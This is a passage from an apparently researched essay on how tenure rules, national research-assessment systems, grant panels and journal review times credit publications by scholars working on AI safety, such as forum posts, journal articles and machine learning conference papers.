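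Departments required articles more often than books. At doctoral institutions, 65% of chairs expected at least one journal article a year. A book was required by 10%, a book from a university press by 17%, and two books, one of them from a university press, by 11%, so at most 38% required any book. At bachelor's institutions, 82% had no book requirement and 28% required neither a book nor an article. A political scientist who taught well at a teaching college could have spent much of her time on forum posts without risking her job.

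Marshall and Rothgeb (2011), in *So You Want Tenure?*, used the same answers to look for predictors of tenure denial. They had no information about individual candidates, so they examined whether a department had turned down at least one person in the past five years, which 22% had. They separately examined whether higher authorities had overruled a positive recommendation, which had happened at 17% of departments. Each model controlled for department size because larger departments had more candidates to reject.

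Departments that expected more articles were more likely to have denied someone tenure. The probability was about 16 percentage points higher in departments that expected two or more a year than in those that expected none. It was 10 points lower where articles about teaching political science counted as much as other research, and 16 points lower where the department considered advising students important. The number of books required and requirements to publish in the most prestigious journals or as sole author made no clear difference to denials. Departments that required more books were slightly less likely to have a recommendation overruled, but the evidence for this is weak.

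Marshall and Rothgeb's data do not really support their conclusion that, for many departments, the key to tenure is to publish as many articles as possible. A department with a high requirement may turn down more candidates because more of them miss it, but this does not show whether a candidate with ten articles does better than one with six, or whether a good book would serve a candidate equally well. The models also explain little of the variation between departments. The surveys are more useful as a record of what chairs said they required in 2008 than as a guide to who gets tenure.

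Newer evidence suggests that the basic requirements have not changed much. For *Policy School Deans Want It All* (2022), Desch, Goldgeier and colleagues surveyed the chairs of the fifty leading political science departments and the deans of professional schools of international affairs. Both groups wanted peer-reviewed work in high-impact journals and with leading university presses. The deans also expected their faculty to engage with policy and the wider public. The survey suggests that an AI governance specialist at a policy school could not substitute government briefings for some of her articles and would have to produce both.

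The University of Pittsburgh's *Criteria and Guidelines for Promotion to Associate Professor with Tenure* (2024) offer political scientists two routes: 6 to 8 peer-reviewed articles in leading general journals and good specialist ones, or a peer-reviewed book from a high-quality scholarly press and 2 or 3 articles that make distinct contributions. A book therefore counts for about four or five articles. The press's editorial board must have given the revised book final approval by the day the department votes, so a contract for an unfinished book is not enough.

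Boston University's *Department of Political Science Expectations for Tenure and Promotion* (2023) accepts books, articles in leading journals, and articles in journals specific to the candidate's subfield or research area. It describes these standards as guidelines rather than rigid constraints. At Texas A&M University-Commerce, candidates can meet the main publication requirement with one book or two items from a list that includes peer-reviewed articles. The book can be interdisciplinary if it requires significant expertise in political science, so a book on how governments might regulate AI could qualify.

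### A paper on an AI treaty

Suppose a political scientist at Pittsburgh studies whether governments could check one another's compliance with a limit on training large AI models. She first writes a report for a think tank, because officials want an answer this year. She then gives talks on it, builds a database of past inspection agreements, and submits a longer manuscript to a journal.

For most of that time she has gained little that counts. Under Pittsburgh's guidelines, invited lectures and databases strengthen a case but cannot substitute for scholarly publications. The guidelines do not mention think-tank reports, which would presumably count for no more. While the manuscript is under review, it can inform the department's view of her future promise, but it becomes one of her 6 to 8 articles only when the journal accepts it. An ICML position paper making the same argument would be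 peer-reviewed, but it would not be in a political science journal, and the guidelines make no provision for conference proceedings. Original research published as a chapter in an edited book from a good scholarly press can count towards the total, so the argument might help her case more there, even if fewer people in AI saw it.

Pittsburgh's school of arts and sciences asks for special care with interdisciplinary work and work of significant societal impact, and she might appeal to that passage. But according to a footnote, apparently to this passage, the provision does not normally apply to the department's tenure evaluations unless the candidate's third-year review explicitly discussed it. She would therefore have to raise the matter years before her tenure evaluation.

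The *RTP Definitions and Standards* (2024) of the political science department at CSU Dominguez Hills are simpler. They recognize published books and peer-reviewed articles outright, and they count other work as scholarship if the department and the faculty member agree beforehand. Of these political science guidelines, they give a machine learning paper the clearest way to earn credit, though here too the faculty member has to ask early.

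Many political scientists think that the profession gives too little credit for work outside journals. *Policy-Relevant Publications and Tenure Decisions in International Relations* draws on a survey that asked scholars how much their institutions valued various publications at the time of tenure, compared with an article in a top peer-reviewed journal, and how much the discipline should value them. The publications included policy reports, newspaper articles and posts on leading political science blogs. Scholars judged that tenure decisions undervalued the kinds of publication usually considered relevant to policy. Those with and without tenure shared this view, as did those who did and did not consider their own research policy-relevant. Even if the people who vote on tenure agree, they may not loosen the rules, because they also have to defend their recommendation to a dean.

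### Psychology and registered reports

Psychologists usually build their records from journal articles reporting empirical studies, and in experimental fields a book seldom replaces these. Articles often have several authors, so committees look for papers on which the candidate is first author or led the project. Because shared authorship is common, joint work with computer scientists raises less suspicion than it does in philosophy, but being fourth of nine authors on a machine learning paper will not show that a psychologist can run her own research programme.

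Psychologists adopted **preregistration** to make results more trustworthy. Researchers post a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses in a public registry before they collect data. Readers can then see whether the researchers changed their hypothesis to fit the results. The journal still reviews the paper after the study is over and can reject it because the results are dull.

In a **registered report**, referees review the study before it is run. The authors submit the introduction, methods and planned analyses, and referees judge whether the question matters and whether the method could answer it. They may also ask for changes. If the editor is satisfied, the journal gives an "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish whatever the result, provided that the authors follow the plan and interpret the data sensibly. The authors then run the study, and referees review the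 finished paper, mainly to check that the authors followed the plan. The authors can add analyses that they thought of later if they label them as exploratory.

Registered reports might help with the over-interpretation that the paper on scheming and the ape-language experiments warned about. A psychologist might test whether safety researchers over-interpret what AI systems write by showing two groups the same transcripts and telling only one group that the system may be scheming. With a registered report, the journal would accept her design before anyone knew whether the warning made a difference. If it made none, she would still have a publication, whereas at an ordinary journal a null result could leave a year's work unpublished.

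| Step | Preregistered study | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authors post the plan | Authors submit the plan to a journal |
| 2 | Authors collect and analyse the data | Referees review the plan |
| 3 | Authors submit the finished paper | Journal gives in-principle acceptance |
| 4 | Referees review the paper, results included | Authors collect and analyse the data |
| 5 | Journal accepts or rejects the paper | Referees check the finished paper against the plan |

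However, she has to wait for referees before she starts. That is tolerable if she wants to study how people read transcripts, which should not change much in a few months. It is a greater problem if she wants to test a particular AI model, since the company may have withdrawn it by the time she can begin. She could ask the journal to approve a rule for choosing the model, such as using the most capable one publicly available on the day data collection starts, but referees would then be approving a study of a system none of them had seen.

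It is also unclear whether an in-principle acceptance would help a psychologist with a tenure committee. It is much stronger evidence than a paper under review, because the journal has made a commitment. But she still has to do the study, and a committee that defined "forthcoming" as strictly as Arizona State's philosophers do would not count it yet. If she is close to her tenure decision, she may therefore prefer to write an ordinary article, even for a question that a registered report would answer better.

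Some psychologists are familiar with refereed conference papers. Many cognitive scientists work in psychology departments, and their annual conference publishes full papers in its proceedings. Colleagues who attend it could explain ICML to the rest of a committee. They would probably treat an ICML paper as a useful addition to a record of journal articles, though this is a guess based on the field's habits rather than a written rule.

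## National assessment rules and research grants

In many countries the state sets some of the standards that academic staff have to meet. It decides how much each kind of publication counts and gives universities money, or the right to award degrees, according to their results. Universities then press their staff to publish accordingly. A philosopher or lawyer may therefore mistake a national rule for her head of department's preference in journals.

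Five national systems treat the same text quite differently:

| System | Journal article | Conference paper | Preprint or forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1 unit of subsidy | At most 0.5 units | Nothing |
| Poland | 20–200 points if the journal is on the list, otherwise 5 | 20–200 points if the conference is on the list, 5 if only indexed | Nothing |
| Italy (humanities and social sciences, rules before the 2026 reform) | Counts towards a threshold, with a separate threshold for "class A" journals | At best counts like a book chapter | Nothing |
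| China since 2020 | Can be one of a few representative works | Can be one too, if the conference is a leading one | No general national credit |
| United Kingdom | Panel judges the content | Panel judges the content | Admissible if it is original research |

### South Africa's payment per publication

South Africa has the simplest rule. Under the Department of Higher Education and Training's *Research Outputs Policy* (2015), public universities report their publications every year and receive a subsidy based on the units those publications earn. A journal article or a chapter in a scholarly book earns one unit, and a book of 300 pages or more earns ten. The policy is still in use. The law faculty at the University of Cape Town, for example, refers its staff to it along with the journal lists for the 2026 count.

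The department accepts electronic publications, but they must be peer reviewed before publication. Readers on the Alignment Forum comment after a post is published, so a forum post does not qualify, however expert its readers are.

According to the South African Government, the department spent R5.227 billion on university research output in 2022/23, up from R1.125 billion in 2004/05. Both figures include payments for master's and doctoral graduates, so they do not measure the payment for a single article.

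The policy pays universities, not authors, and advises universities to be cautious about rewarding authors directly because this has encouraged "perverse behaviour in some cases". But a university can still pass on the pressure by telling researchers how many units each type of publication earns. DUT (2024), guidance from Durban University of Technology on what it expects researchers to publish, lists these units next to the annual reporting dates, along with incentives for supervisors of R5,000 for each master's degree and R15,000 for each doctorate. A lawyer there who is deciding where to send a paper on AI liability can see in the guidance that a conference paper earns at most half as many units as a journal article. Either way, the reward is slow, since the university reports a 2022 article in 2023 and sees the result in 2024.

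If AIES accepts her paper, publishing the full text in the proceedings earns her university at most half a unit. She can instead publish only a one-page abstract, which AIES allows. The abstract earns nothing, but if a journal later accepts the full paper, that article could earn a full unit. The university can't normally claim for both the proceedings paper and the journal article, because it may claim only once for each output.

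Co-writing a paper with an AI safety nonprofit reduces the subsidy a South African university receives for it. Universities share the subsidy according to the authors' affiliations, regardless of who did most of the work, and authors outside the country's public universities cannot claim any. If two of a paper's three authors worked for a foreign nonprofit, the third author's university would apparently get a third of a unit for a journal article and a sixth for a conference paper. The department also generally pays nothing for commissioned research, so a donor-commissioned report would probably earn nothing even if experts had reviewed it.

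Conference papers also involve more paperwork. The University of Cape Town tells its researchers that the department has suspended its own list of accredited conferences until it has stricter criteria. Proceedings must meet the policy's criteria, which include evidence of peer review and an editorial board or organizing committee drawn mostly from more than one institution. Short papers and extended abstracts do not qualify. ICML proceedings would probably qualify easily, but those of a small workshop on AI governance might not.

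An article brings in the same amount of money in any approved journal, whether a leading economics journal or a modest local one, and two short articles bring in twice as much as one long one. The department seems aware of the temptation to split work, since it urges academics to keep the integrity of scholarship in mind when dividing their results between articles. But a philosopher with one long argument about AI risk would still bring in more money by splitting it.

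### Poland's point list

The Polish system creates almost the opposite incentive. *Evaluation of the quality of scientific activities in 2026*, Gdańsk University of Technology's guide for its researchers, explains that an article earns the points assigned to the journal that publishes it. These points help determine the category, from A+ to C, that each discipline at a university receives, and the category affects the university's subsidy and its right to award degrees.

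The Polish science minister's regulation of 30 April, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie sporządzania wykazu wydawnictw monografii naukowych oraz wykazu czasopism naukowych* (2026), sets the current rules for awarding points to journals and conferences. A national commission first ranks journals by citation indicators. Those at or above the 93rd percentile get 200 points, those from the 75th get 140, from the 50th 100, from the 25th 70, and the rest 40. In the humanities and social sciences, experts can propose a reassessment if they think the result understates or overstates a journal's standing.

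A conference gets on the list only if it appears in ICORE, an international ranking of computing conferences, and the bibliography dblp indexes its proceedings. Conferences in ICORE's top category, A*, receive 200 points, those in A receive 140, B 70 and C 40. ICML is an A* conference and dblp covers it. The commission may raise or lower any of these scores by up to two steps, but must give reasons.

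The minister's *Rozporządzenie Ministra Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego w sprawie ewaluacji jakości działalności naukowej* (2019), last amended in July 2025, sets out how a paper's points reach the university. Let V be the points of the journal or conference, m the number of authors, and k the number of authors whom the university can count in the discipline. The university receives P points:

- P = V, if V is 100, 140 or 200
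- P = V√(k/m), if V is 40 or 70
- P = V(k/m), if V is 20 or 5

In the last two cases P cannot fall below a tenth of V. Imagine that a philosopher at a Polish university writes a paper on whether safety tests can detect deceptive AI systems, with two co-authors at a nonprofit abroad. Then k = 1 and m = 3, and the result depends on where they publish it:

| Where the paper appears | V | P | Share of her quota |
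|---|---|---|---|
| Journal at the 80th percentile | 140 | 140 | 1 |
| ICML | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Category B conference | 70 | 40.4 | 0.58 |
| Indexed conference that is not on the list | 5 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| Preprint or forum post | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters because the evaluation limits how much of its researchers' work a university can count. Each paper uses up a share U = P/(Vk) of the author's quota. A full-time researcher can contribute at most four shares in an evaluation period, and a discipline can contribute at most an average of three per full-time researcher. An author's points for a paper, P/k, divided by U always equal V, the points assigned to the journal or conference. Co-authors can reduce how much of the quota a paper uses, but they don't change the points per full share. Once a department has filled its quota, it can raise its score only by replacing low-scoring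 papers with higher-scoring ones, so a fifth article in a minor journal may add nothing.

On these figures, the ICML paper is worth 60 points more than the article in a good philosophy journal, so the claim that only journal articles count is false of Poland's national rules. It matters little that ICML is a computing conference, since a publication counts in philosophy if its subject is connected with the author's research in that discipline. But only papers from conferences that computer scientists have ranked can earn this many points. A refereed paper in the proceedings of a philosophy conference would usually earn 5 points if a recognized international database indexed it, and nothing otherwise.

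Computer scientists had argued for this treatment. The informatics committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences said in a February 2026 resolution (Komitet Informatyki PAN (2026)) that A* and A conferences serve the same role in computing as journals in the top quarter of their field. It warned that devaluing them would distort incentives for young researchers, who depend on conference papers to build a career. Philosophers who publish at ICML also benefit from this argument, although computer scientists made it for their own field.

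Authors may not know how many points an article will earn when they submit it, because a publication normally takes its score from the latest list in the calendar year in which it appears in final form. The Medical University of Silesia's library guide, *Punktacja stosowana w publikacjach w latach 2017-2026*, dates the current list to 5 January 2024. According to Lodz University of Technology's *New deadline for publication of the list of scientific journals* (2026), the ministry plans to finish the next list by the end of 2026 and sign it in early 2027. Someone who submits an article now and waits two years may therefore find that the journal's score has changed. The risk is smaller with a conference that decides after three months.

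These rules would also put a new alignment research journal, such as the one researchers have announced, at a disadvantage. In Poland, an article in a peer-reviewed journal that is not on the list earns 5 points. The commission could add the new journal to the list with 20 points if a database such as the Directory of Open Access Journals included it. Indexing in Scopus would normally raise this to 40, even before the journal had any citation indicators. In South Africa, articles would earn nothing until an approved index included the journal. Philosophers and lawyers in both countries therefore have a reason to avoid the journal in its early years, when it most needs good papers.

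### Counting in Italy and China

Italy has applied publication thresholds to individual researchers. Under a 2010 law, universities could normally appoint associate and full professors only if they held a national qualification, the *abilitazione scientifica nazionale*. In the humanities, law and most social sciences, candidates faced three thresholds: one for articles and book chapters, one for articles in class A journals, and one for books. They generally had to reach two of the three before a national panel judged the quality of their work. ANVUR, the national evaluation agency, decides which journals are in class A.

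A philosopher with five ICML papers and no book would have struggled to meet the thresholds. The proceedings are not a class A journal, and even if each paper counted as a chapter, she would have reached only one threshold. Forum posts would not have counted towards any. In evidence to the Italian parliament, ADI, an association of doctoral students and early-career researchers, argued that ANVUR's journal classification adds another layer of arbitrariness and that a doctorate should be enough to enter a competition for a post (ADI 2026).

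Italy's parliament has abolished the qualification but kept national minimum requirements. A supporter of the reform said in the Senate that assessing candidates both nationally and locally had caused lawsuits, uneven decisions and false expectations. The new law, *Revisione delle modalita' di accesso, valutazione e reclutamento del personale ricercatore* (2026), entered into force in August. It gave the minister ninety days to set requirements for each group of disciplines, based on a proposal from ANVUR. The requirements must take into account teaching and research, participation in competitively funded projects, and minimum indicators of the quantity, continuity and timing of publications. Candidates will declare online that they meet them. The old system applies until the requirements and the new rules for forming committees are in place.

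Local committees will have more to do. A committee for a professorial competition normally has one member chosen by the university and four drawn by lot from national lists. Candidates submit ten to fifteen publications, discuss them with the committee and teach a trial lesson. The process makes it more likely that someone will read an unusual paper carefully, but a candidate who has written two very good papers on AI risk still needs at least eight other publications.

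The law also puts pressure on the university after it appoints someone. ANVUR will evaluate appointees three years after they start work, and the result will affect the university's share of state funding. A department might therefore prefer a candidate whose next papers will score well under ANVUR's guidelines, whatever the committee thought of her existing ones. CNSU (2026), a July opinion from the national student council, addressed the decrees that the ministry still had to write. Much depends on these decrees because the law names the indicators without giving any numbers.

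China has tried more directly to reduce the effect of publication counts on careers. Universities there had long used the number of papers a researcher had in the Science Citation Index, a commercial database of journals, in decisions on hiring, promotion and bonuses. In February 2020, the education and science ministries told them to stop treating these counts as a direct measure of quality and to stop paying cash rewards for papers. For much state-funded research, assessors were to look at a few representative works, at least a third of them in Chinese journals. The education ministry issued similar instructions for philosophy and the social sciences at the end of the year.

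The science ministry's definition of high-quality papers includes papers in leading international journals, influential Chinese journals and leading academic conferences. A computer scientist with an ICML paper can therefore cite a national rule. It is less clear that a philosopher could, because the definition comes from science and technology policy. The instructions also give researchers no general right to credit for preprints or online essays. Universities must still compare hundreds of candidates, and many still use their own lists of good journals and conferences, so the old hierarchy can remain after the national count has ended.

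### The UK Research Excellence Framework

The British system is formally the most open of the five. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics read a sample of each university's work and rate it from one star to four, or leave it unclassified. The funding bodies use the results to decide how to distribute a large block grant. In England, only work rated three or four stars counts towards a university's share.

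REF 2029 (2025), the rules on outputs for the next exercise, admits any product of research, which it defines as "a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared". Examples include software, datasets, policy summaries and several types of report. Panels may not regard one form of output as better than another. The 2021 exercise had categories for website content and working papers, and the new guidance recommends the 2021 list as a good indication of what to expect. A forum post with an original argument about AI deception would therefore be admissible without being presented as a journal article.

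Universities submitted a much narrower range of work in 2021. Journal articles made up most outputs overall. The philosophy and law panels received mainly articles, books and chapters, and of the three panels, only computer science received many conference papers. Websites and working papers made up a very small share in all three. This suggests that the people who chose the submissions either had little good work in these forms or did not want to risk submitting it. It does not prove that panels would have marked such work down, since they saw so little of it.

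For 2029, a department submits only 2.5 outputs for each full-time equivalent researcher, so a philosophy department with ten submits 25. These outputs account for 55% of its overall result. If the department has a strong forum post and a strong article, and colleagues disagree about how a panel would receive the post, the article is the safer choice, even if the panel would judge both fairly.

Universities often rehearse the choice of which outputs to submit years in advance. Bournemouth University's *REF mock exercise 2026* (2026), its third formal mock exercise for 2029, invited everyone who conducts or supports research to nominate up to five outputs. It encourages a range of types, from journal articles and conference proceedings to films and digital artefacts, and aims to include most eligible staff while raising the quality of the submission. Although the university welcomes many forms,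 authors there know that colleagues will compare their work with everyone else's.

Pressure on individual researchers has eased in one respect, because the REF no longer requires a minimum number of outputs from each member of staff, according to the University of York's *REF 2029 condensed guidance*. A department can therefore submit nothing by a philosopher who is spending four years on a difficult book. It is expected to submit at most five outputs by any one person, but it can exceed that number if it explains why. A long book can count as two outputs if the panel accepts the case for it.

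The rules for people who change jobs matter more to AI safety researchers. A university can normally submit a paper only if one of the main authors had a job there that included research, either when the paper came out or while the author was doing the research. Suppose a researcher publishes six good papers at an AI safety nonprofit and then joins a British philosophy department. The department usually cannot submit any of them, whether they appeared in journals or on a forum, but it can submit a book she published up to five years before she arrived. REF 2029 is meant to make universities hire for future work. Her old journal articles have no direct advantage over her old posts, though they may still persuade a hiring committee that she will write more articles.

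Research students gain nothing directly from the formal openness, because a university cannot submit work that they wrote alone. Much early writing on AI safety forums comes from these students. A doctoral student whose forum post changes the debate would need to write a further paper, either with an eligible colleague or after getting a research job, for the work to count.

Journal articles, and conference papers in proceedings with an ISSN, must also meet the open access policy, according to Ulster University. Other outputs, including forum posts, have no such requirement. From 2026, the policy lets publishers delay free access by up to twelve months in the panels that cover law and philosophy, and by up to six months in the panel that covers computer science. Submitting both a post and the article based on it would not help, because a panel counts shared material only once.

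### How grant panels and donors read a record

Unlike an assessment exercise, a grant panel has to decide whether an applicant can carry out a proposed project, and her past publications are only part of the evidence. Some public funders have given this as a reason for moving away from long publication lists.

The main alternative is a narrative CV, in which applicants describe what they have contributed and why it mattered. The version used by UK Research and Innovation, the main British public research funder, has four headings: new ideas, tools or knowledge; the development of other people; the wider research community; and wider society. A philosopher could write, with evidence, that her forum post led an AI company to change how it tests its models. The post might not appear on a conventional list of publications.

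Other funders have kept the list but shortened it and admitted more types of work. The US National Science Foundation asks for up to ten "products", which can include datasets and software as long as others can cite and access them. The European Research Council lets applicants describe up to ten outputs in their own words. Italy's new ministry guidelines for public research calls recognise other ways of producing and transferring knowledge alongside scientific publications, according to Italpress' *Dal MUR nuove linee guida sui bandi di ricerca*. They also keep peer review central and call for more assessors from abroad.

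These changes allow a panel to credit a forum post, but its members still need a way to judge it. A legal scholar on a general social science panel may have twenty applications to read and no way to tell whether a post on interpretability was original, so she may rely on journal names instead. Narrative CVs also take longer to read and may favour people who write well about themselves, which could help philosophers but is a poor measure of research ability.

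Philanthropic funders of AI safety often know the informal literature well. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds both individuals and organizations, has cited applicants' online writing when explaining its grants. In its 2025 call for technical safety research, Coefficient Giving asked applicants to start with an expression of interest of at most 300 words. An assessor who already reads the Alignment Forum can follow a link to a post and judge the argument, so applicants can show that they can do research without first publishing in a journal.

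This is an advantage for someone early in her career, but it depends on a small group of readers. An economist whose report circulates only among central bankers may be as unfamiliar to a safety donor as a LessWrong author is to a public grant panel. Public panels usually have formal rules on conflicts of interest and draw assessors from many institutions, while a small fund can decide faster but its staff may know the applicants personally. Having staff read the work does not prevent favouritism and can make it harder to detect.

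A donor's grant may also be worth less to a university than its size suggests. The Italian law gives weight to projects that won competitive national, European or international calls, so money from a fund that accepts applications all year round might not qualify. A South African university would need to show that a donor's grant was not a commission before it could expect a subsidy for the resulting article.

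### Reform of research assessment

Two international agreements aim to change how research is assessed. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) grew out of a meeting of journal editors and publishers in 2012. Its central recommendation is not to use journal-based measures, such as the impact factor, to judge individual articles or researchers. The impact factor is roughly the average number of recent citations per article in a journal, so it is a poor guide to any particular article. DORA also recommends that institutions consider the value of other outputs, including datasets and software.

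The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) brings together universities, funders and other organizations that signed an agreement in 2022. They commit to recognizing diverse contributions to research, basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgement with peer review at its centre, and abandoning inappropriate uses of journal-based metrics. Peer review here means that experts judge a researcher's work when they assess her. A committee could therefore comply by reading an unrefereed preprint carefully. It could also comply by reading only refereed articles, as long as it did not rank them by impact factor.

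Neither agreement requires anyone to give forum posts the same weight as articles. DORA would help a philosopher with an excellent paper more if it appeared in an obscure journal than if it appeared in no journal. CoARA's promise to recognize diverse contributions could be more useful to AI safety researchers, but it lets each institution decide which contributions deserve recognition.

The evidence that committees have changed is weak. In Italy, ANVUR signed the CoARA agreement, but critics point out that it kept its lists of journals for the humanities and social sciences and its citation-based criteria for the sciences. Poland's ministry revised its regulations in 2025 and 2026, but they still score an article by the journal it appears in, which is close to the practice DORA was meant to end. Departmental criteria have not changed uniformly either. Arizona State's philosophy department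 revised its criteria in 2024 and still considers how selective and well regarded a venue is.

Britain offers better evidence of formal change, since its assessment panels are not allowed to prefer one form of output to another. But universities choose which work to submit, and the 2021 submissions show how little allowing other forms of output can change. A convincing test would compare the people departments hired or promoted before and after a reform, and would include rejected candidates with strong work outside journals.

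Critics also disagree about what should replace the counts. ROARS's *Scienza aperta o valutazione di stato?* (2026), an essay on the Italian system, objects to centralized state evaluation as such. It argues that a central agency has to rely on crude indicators and that researchers then make those indicators their main goal, so people who expect to be judged on quantity will write more even when they have nothing to say or need time to think. On this view, accepting forum posts as outputs would only give researchers something else to produce in bulk.

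Ciavarella and Cacucciolo (2026), in *Reclutamento universitario*, propose a more practical remedy for Italian competitions, which is to have experts read and assess a few works instead of relying on bibliometric thresholds. This would suit a philosopher whose best work on AI safety is one article and one conference paper. It would also take more of the assessors' time, and the Italian reform must work without additional public money.

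## How long a journal article takes

Most of the tenure rules described above give full credit for an article only after a journal has accepted it. Philosophers and social scientists normally submit a paper to one journal at a time, so after a rejection they have to start again elsewhere. American law reviews, which are law journals that students usually edit, are an exception, since authors can send the same manuscript to many of them at once. Researchers who write about AI also risk having the systems they describe go out of date before the article appears.

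### From submission to publication

Suppose the philosopher sends her paper on safety tests to the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. According to the journal's annual report, BJPS (2025), an editor took an average of 13 days in 2024 to reject a paper or assign it to an associate editor, who then began to invite referees. The reports and the associate editor's recommendation took another 50 days and the final decision 9 more, for a total of 72 days.

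Much of that time went on finding referees. The journal sent 1,471 invitations in 2024, an average of six per paper, and people accepted 598. Those who agreed took 32 days on average to return a report. The philosopher Neil Levy, commenting on Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), a post about another journal's figures, blamed the slow process largely on referees, himself included. Ant Eagle, who edits the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, wrote that his university does not reduce his other duties to make time for editing.

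Even if the referees like the paper, they will probably ask for changes. Weatherson recalled in the same discussion that the *Philosophical Review* had gone several years without accepting a paper outright. She revises at her own pace, and the editor will often consult the referees again. Of the 607 papers BJPS received in 2024, 121 were resubmissions. An accepted paper then goes through copyediting, typesetting and proofs. If the journal rejects the paper, she submits it to another journal, where new referees start from scratch and may want the opposite changes.

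PJIP (2024), an online directory of philosophy journals, asked journals about their operations in 2023. It received answers from 17 and added figures that 33 others post on their websites.

| Measure | Average | Journals covered |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 21.1% | 50 |
| Time to desk rejection | 14.2 days | 20 |
| Time for external review | 94.7 days | 27 |
| Time from acceptance to publication | 91 days | 26 |
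| Chance of a revise and resubmit | 16.4% | 20 |
| Papers returned with comments | 45% | 22 |

Few journals could answer every question, so each average covers a different set of journals, and no single journal necessarily matches all of them. PJIP also gives every journal the same weight, regardless of how many papers it receives. *Ergo*, *Analysis*, the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* and *Mind* received 46% of the submissions that 24 journals reported. If busy journals are also more selective than average, which seems likely, the typical submission has less than a 21.1% chance of acceptance.

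The lowest acceptance rates were 1.5% at *Ethics*, 2.2% at the *Philosophical Review* and 3.3% at *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. An acceptance rate can be slightly too low when the journal counts papers it has not yet decided on. Jamie Dreier, a founding editor of another ethics journal, pointed out on Daily Nous that *Ethics* had accepted four of its 2023 submissions by April 2024, and accepted more later. David Wallace thought the 2022 submissions were a better guide. *Ethics* had decided on all but one of those 510 papers and had accepted ten.

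Acceptance rates and decision times can also change quickly. At the *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy* (EuJAP), the acceptance rate fell from 61% in 2021 to 16.3% in 2025, while submissions rose from 42 to 88. The time to a first decision on papers that passed desk review rose from 64 days in 2023 to 80 in 2024. An author who chose the journal for its reputation as an easy one could have been relying on information several years out of date.

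### A model of the delay

A simple model combines these stages. Suppose every journal accepts a paper with the same probability p, and the author keeps submitting until one does. She will need 1/p submissions on average. The last one succeeds, so the average number of rejections is 1/p − 1. Let δ be the share of rejections that editors make at the desk, d the time to a desk rejection, r the time for external review, and q the time from acceptance to publication. The expected time from first submission to publication is then

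T = (1/p − 1)[δd + (1 − δ)r] + r + q

The bracket is the average time lost to one rejection. The remaining terms are the review at the journal that accepts the paper and the production of the article. PJIP's averages for d, r and q give these results:

| Acceptance rate p | Desk share δ | Expected time T |
|---|---|---|
| 21.1% | 0 | about 540 days |
| 21.1% | 0.5 | about 390 days |
| 5% | 0.5 | about 1,220 days |

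An author spends most of the time at journals that reject her paper. When every paper goes to referees, this takes about 354 of the 540 days, and at a 5% acceptance rate it takes 1,035 of the 1,220 days. Faster referees would help, but finding the right journal at the first attempt saves far more time.

The number of submissions a paper needs also varies widely around the average. If each submission has a 21.1% chance of acceptance, half of all papers find a journal within three submissions, but about 9% need more than ten. Two philosophers with equally good papers can therefore wait very different lengths of time for an acceptance.

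The model omits revision, which can add months. It also treats all papers as equal, whereas a strong paper may be accepted at the second attempt while a weak one is rejected by several journals. Each of those rejections lowers the published acceptance rates, so a strong paper's chances are better than the rates suggest. Authors also rarely keep trying journals of the same standing. Many start at the top and move to less selective ones, which shortens the wait but somewhat reduces the credit they get.

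### Checking the model against two journals

BJPS accepted 10% of papers in 2024. Desk rejections took 13 days and rejections with reports took 71. The average for all decisions was 42 days, halfway between these, which suggests that editors made roughly half the rejections at the desk. δ = 0.5 is therefore a reasonable assumption for this journal. With these figures and PJIP's production time, the model again gives about 540 days. BJPS is about twice as selective as the average journal in the survey, but its quick decisions offset this.

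However, the model allows too little time for the submission that succeeds. BJPS took an average of 78 days to ask for major revisions and 39 days to accept a paper. A paper that goes through both decisions spends 117 days with the journal, compared with the 71 the model allows, plus the time the author spends revising.

Authors who reported their experiences with the *Journal of Philosophy* to the APA survey waited an average of 7.7 months for a response and 10.2 months for publication, apparently counted from acceptance. Their overall acceptance rate was 21.55%, while the journal reported accepting 1.6% of 238 submissions for March to May 2024, so successful authors are evidently much more likely to file a report.

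The journal's own response times were also shorter. It took 47 days to reject a paper without comments, 127 with comments, and 142 to ask for a revision. For the first half of 2025, Daily Nous reported averages of 17 days for desk rejections and 77 for rejections with comments. But the journal had not yet decided on 108 of that period's 403 submissions, so these averages leave out slow cases. Still, the journal seems to have become faster, since the ten reports authors filed with the APA survey in 2025 average 2.6 months.

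If an author submitted only to journals that accept 1.6% of papers, at the speeds of spring 2024, the model would predict a wait of more than fifteen years. Nobody does this, so for the most selective journals the model mainly shows that authors have to submit elsewhere. More realistically, the *Journal of Philosophy* might reject the philosopher's paper after 127 days, and BJPS might desk-reject it after 13. A third journal asks for changes after 95 days, she spends two months making them, and the journal accepts the new version 39 days later. Production takes another 91 days, so the paper appears about fourteen months after she first submitted it. That is close to the model's lower estimate, although it took only three submissions.

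### Economics, psychology and machine learning

Economists wait about as long for each decision, but the pattern of rejections is different. David McKenzie, a World Bank economist, collects figures from twelve development economics journals, most recently in *The State of Development Journals 2025* (Development Impact, 2025). On average, editors rejected 72% of submissions without sending them to referees. The rest received a first decision in two to five months, depending on the journal, and about 39% of them were eventually accepted.

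Multiplying these averages gives a success rate of roughly 11% per submission, half the rate in PJIP's survey. The wait is not necessarily twice as long, because editors make about four in five of the rejections themselves, without sending the paper to referees. If a desk rejection takes two weeks and refereeing takes three and a half months, the model gives about a year to acceptance. If the same journals sent every paper to referees, it would give more than two and a half years. For an untenured author, a quick desk rejection is much better than a slow rejection with two reports.

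McKenzie's times run only to the first decision, and revision in economics can take much longer. Jones' paper took about eighteen months from lecture to print, and Heckman and Moktan's took almost three and a half years, though both intervals include further work on the papers. The *Journal of Development Economics* spares short papers a long revision stage. Its editors either reject them or accept them conditionally on minor revisions, which they do not send back to referees. In 2024, the journal received 205 short papers and published 13.

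Psychology has journals with equally low acceptance rates. *Cyberpsychology*, which publishes research on how people behave with technology, took an average of 13 days in 2025 to reject a paper or send it to reviewers. Its *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* reports that the journal accepts around 9% of submissions and that most published articles go through several rounds of revision.

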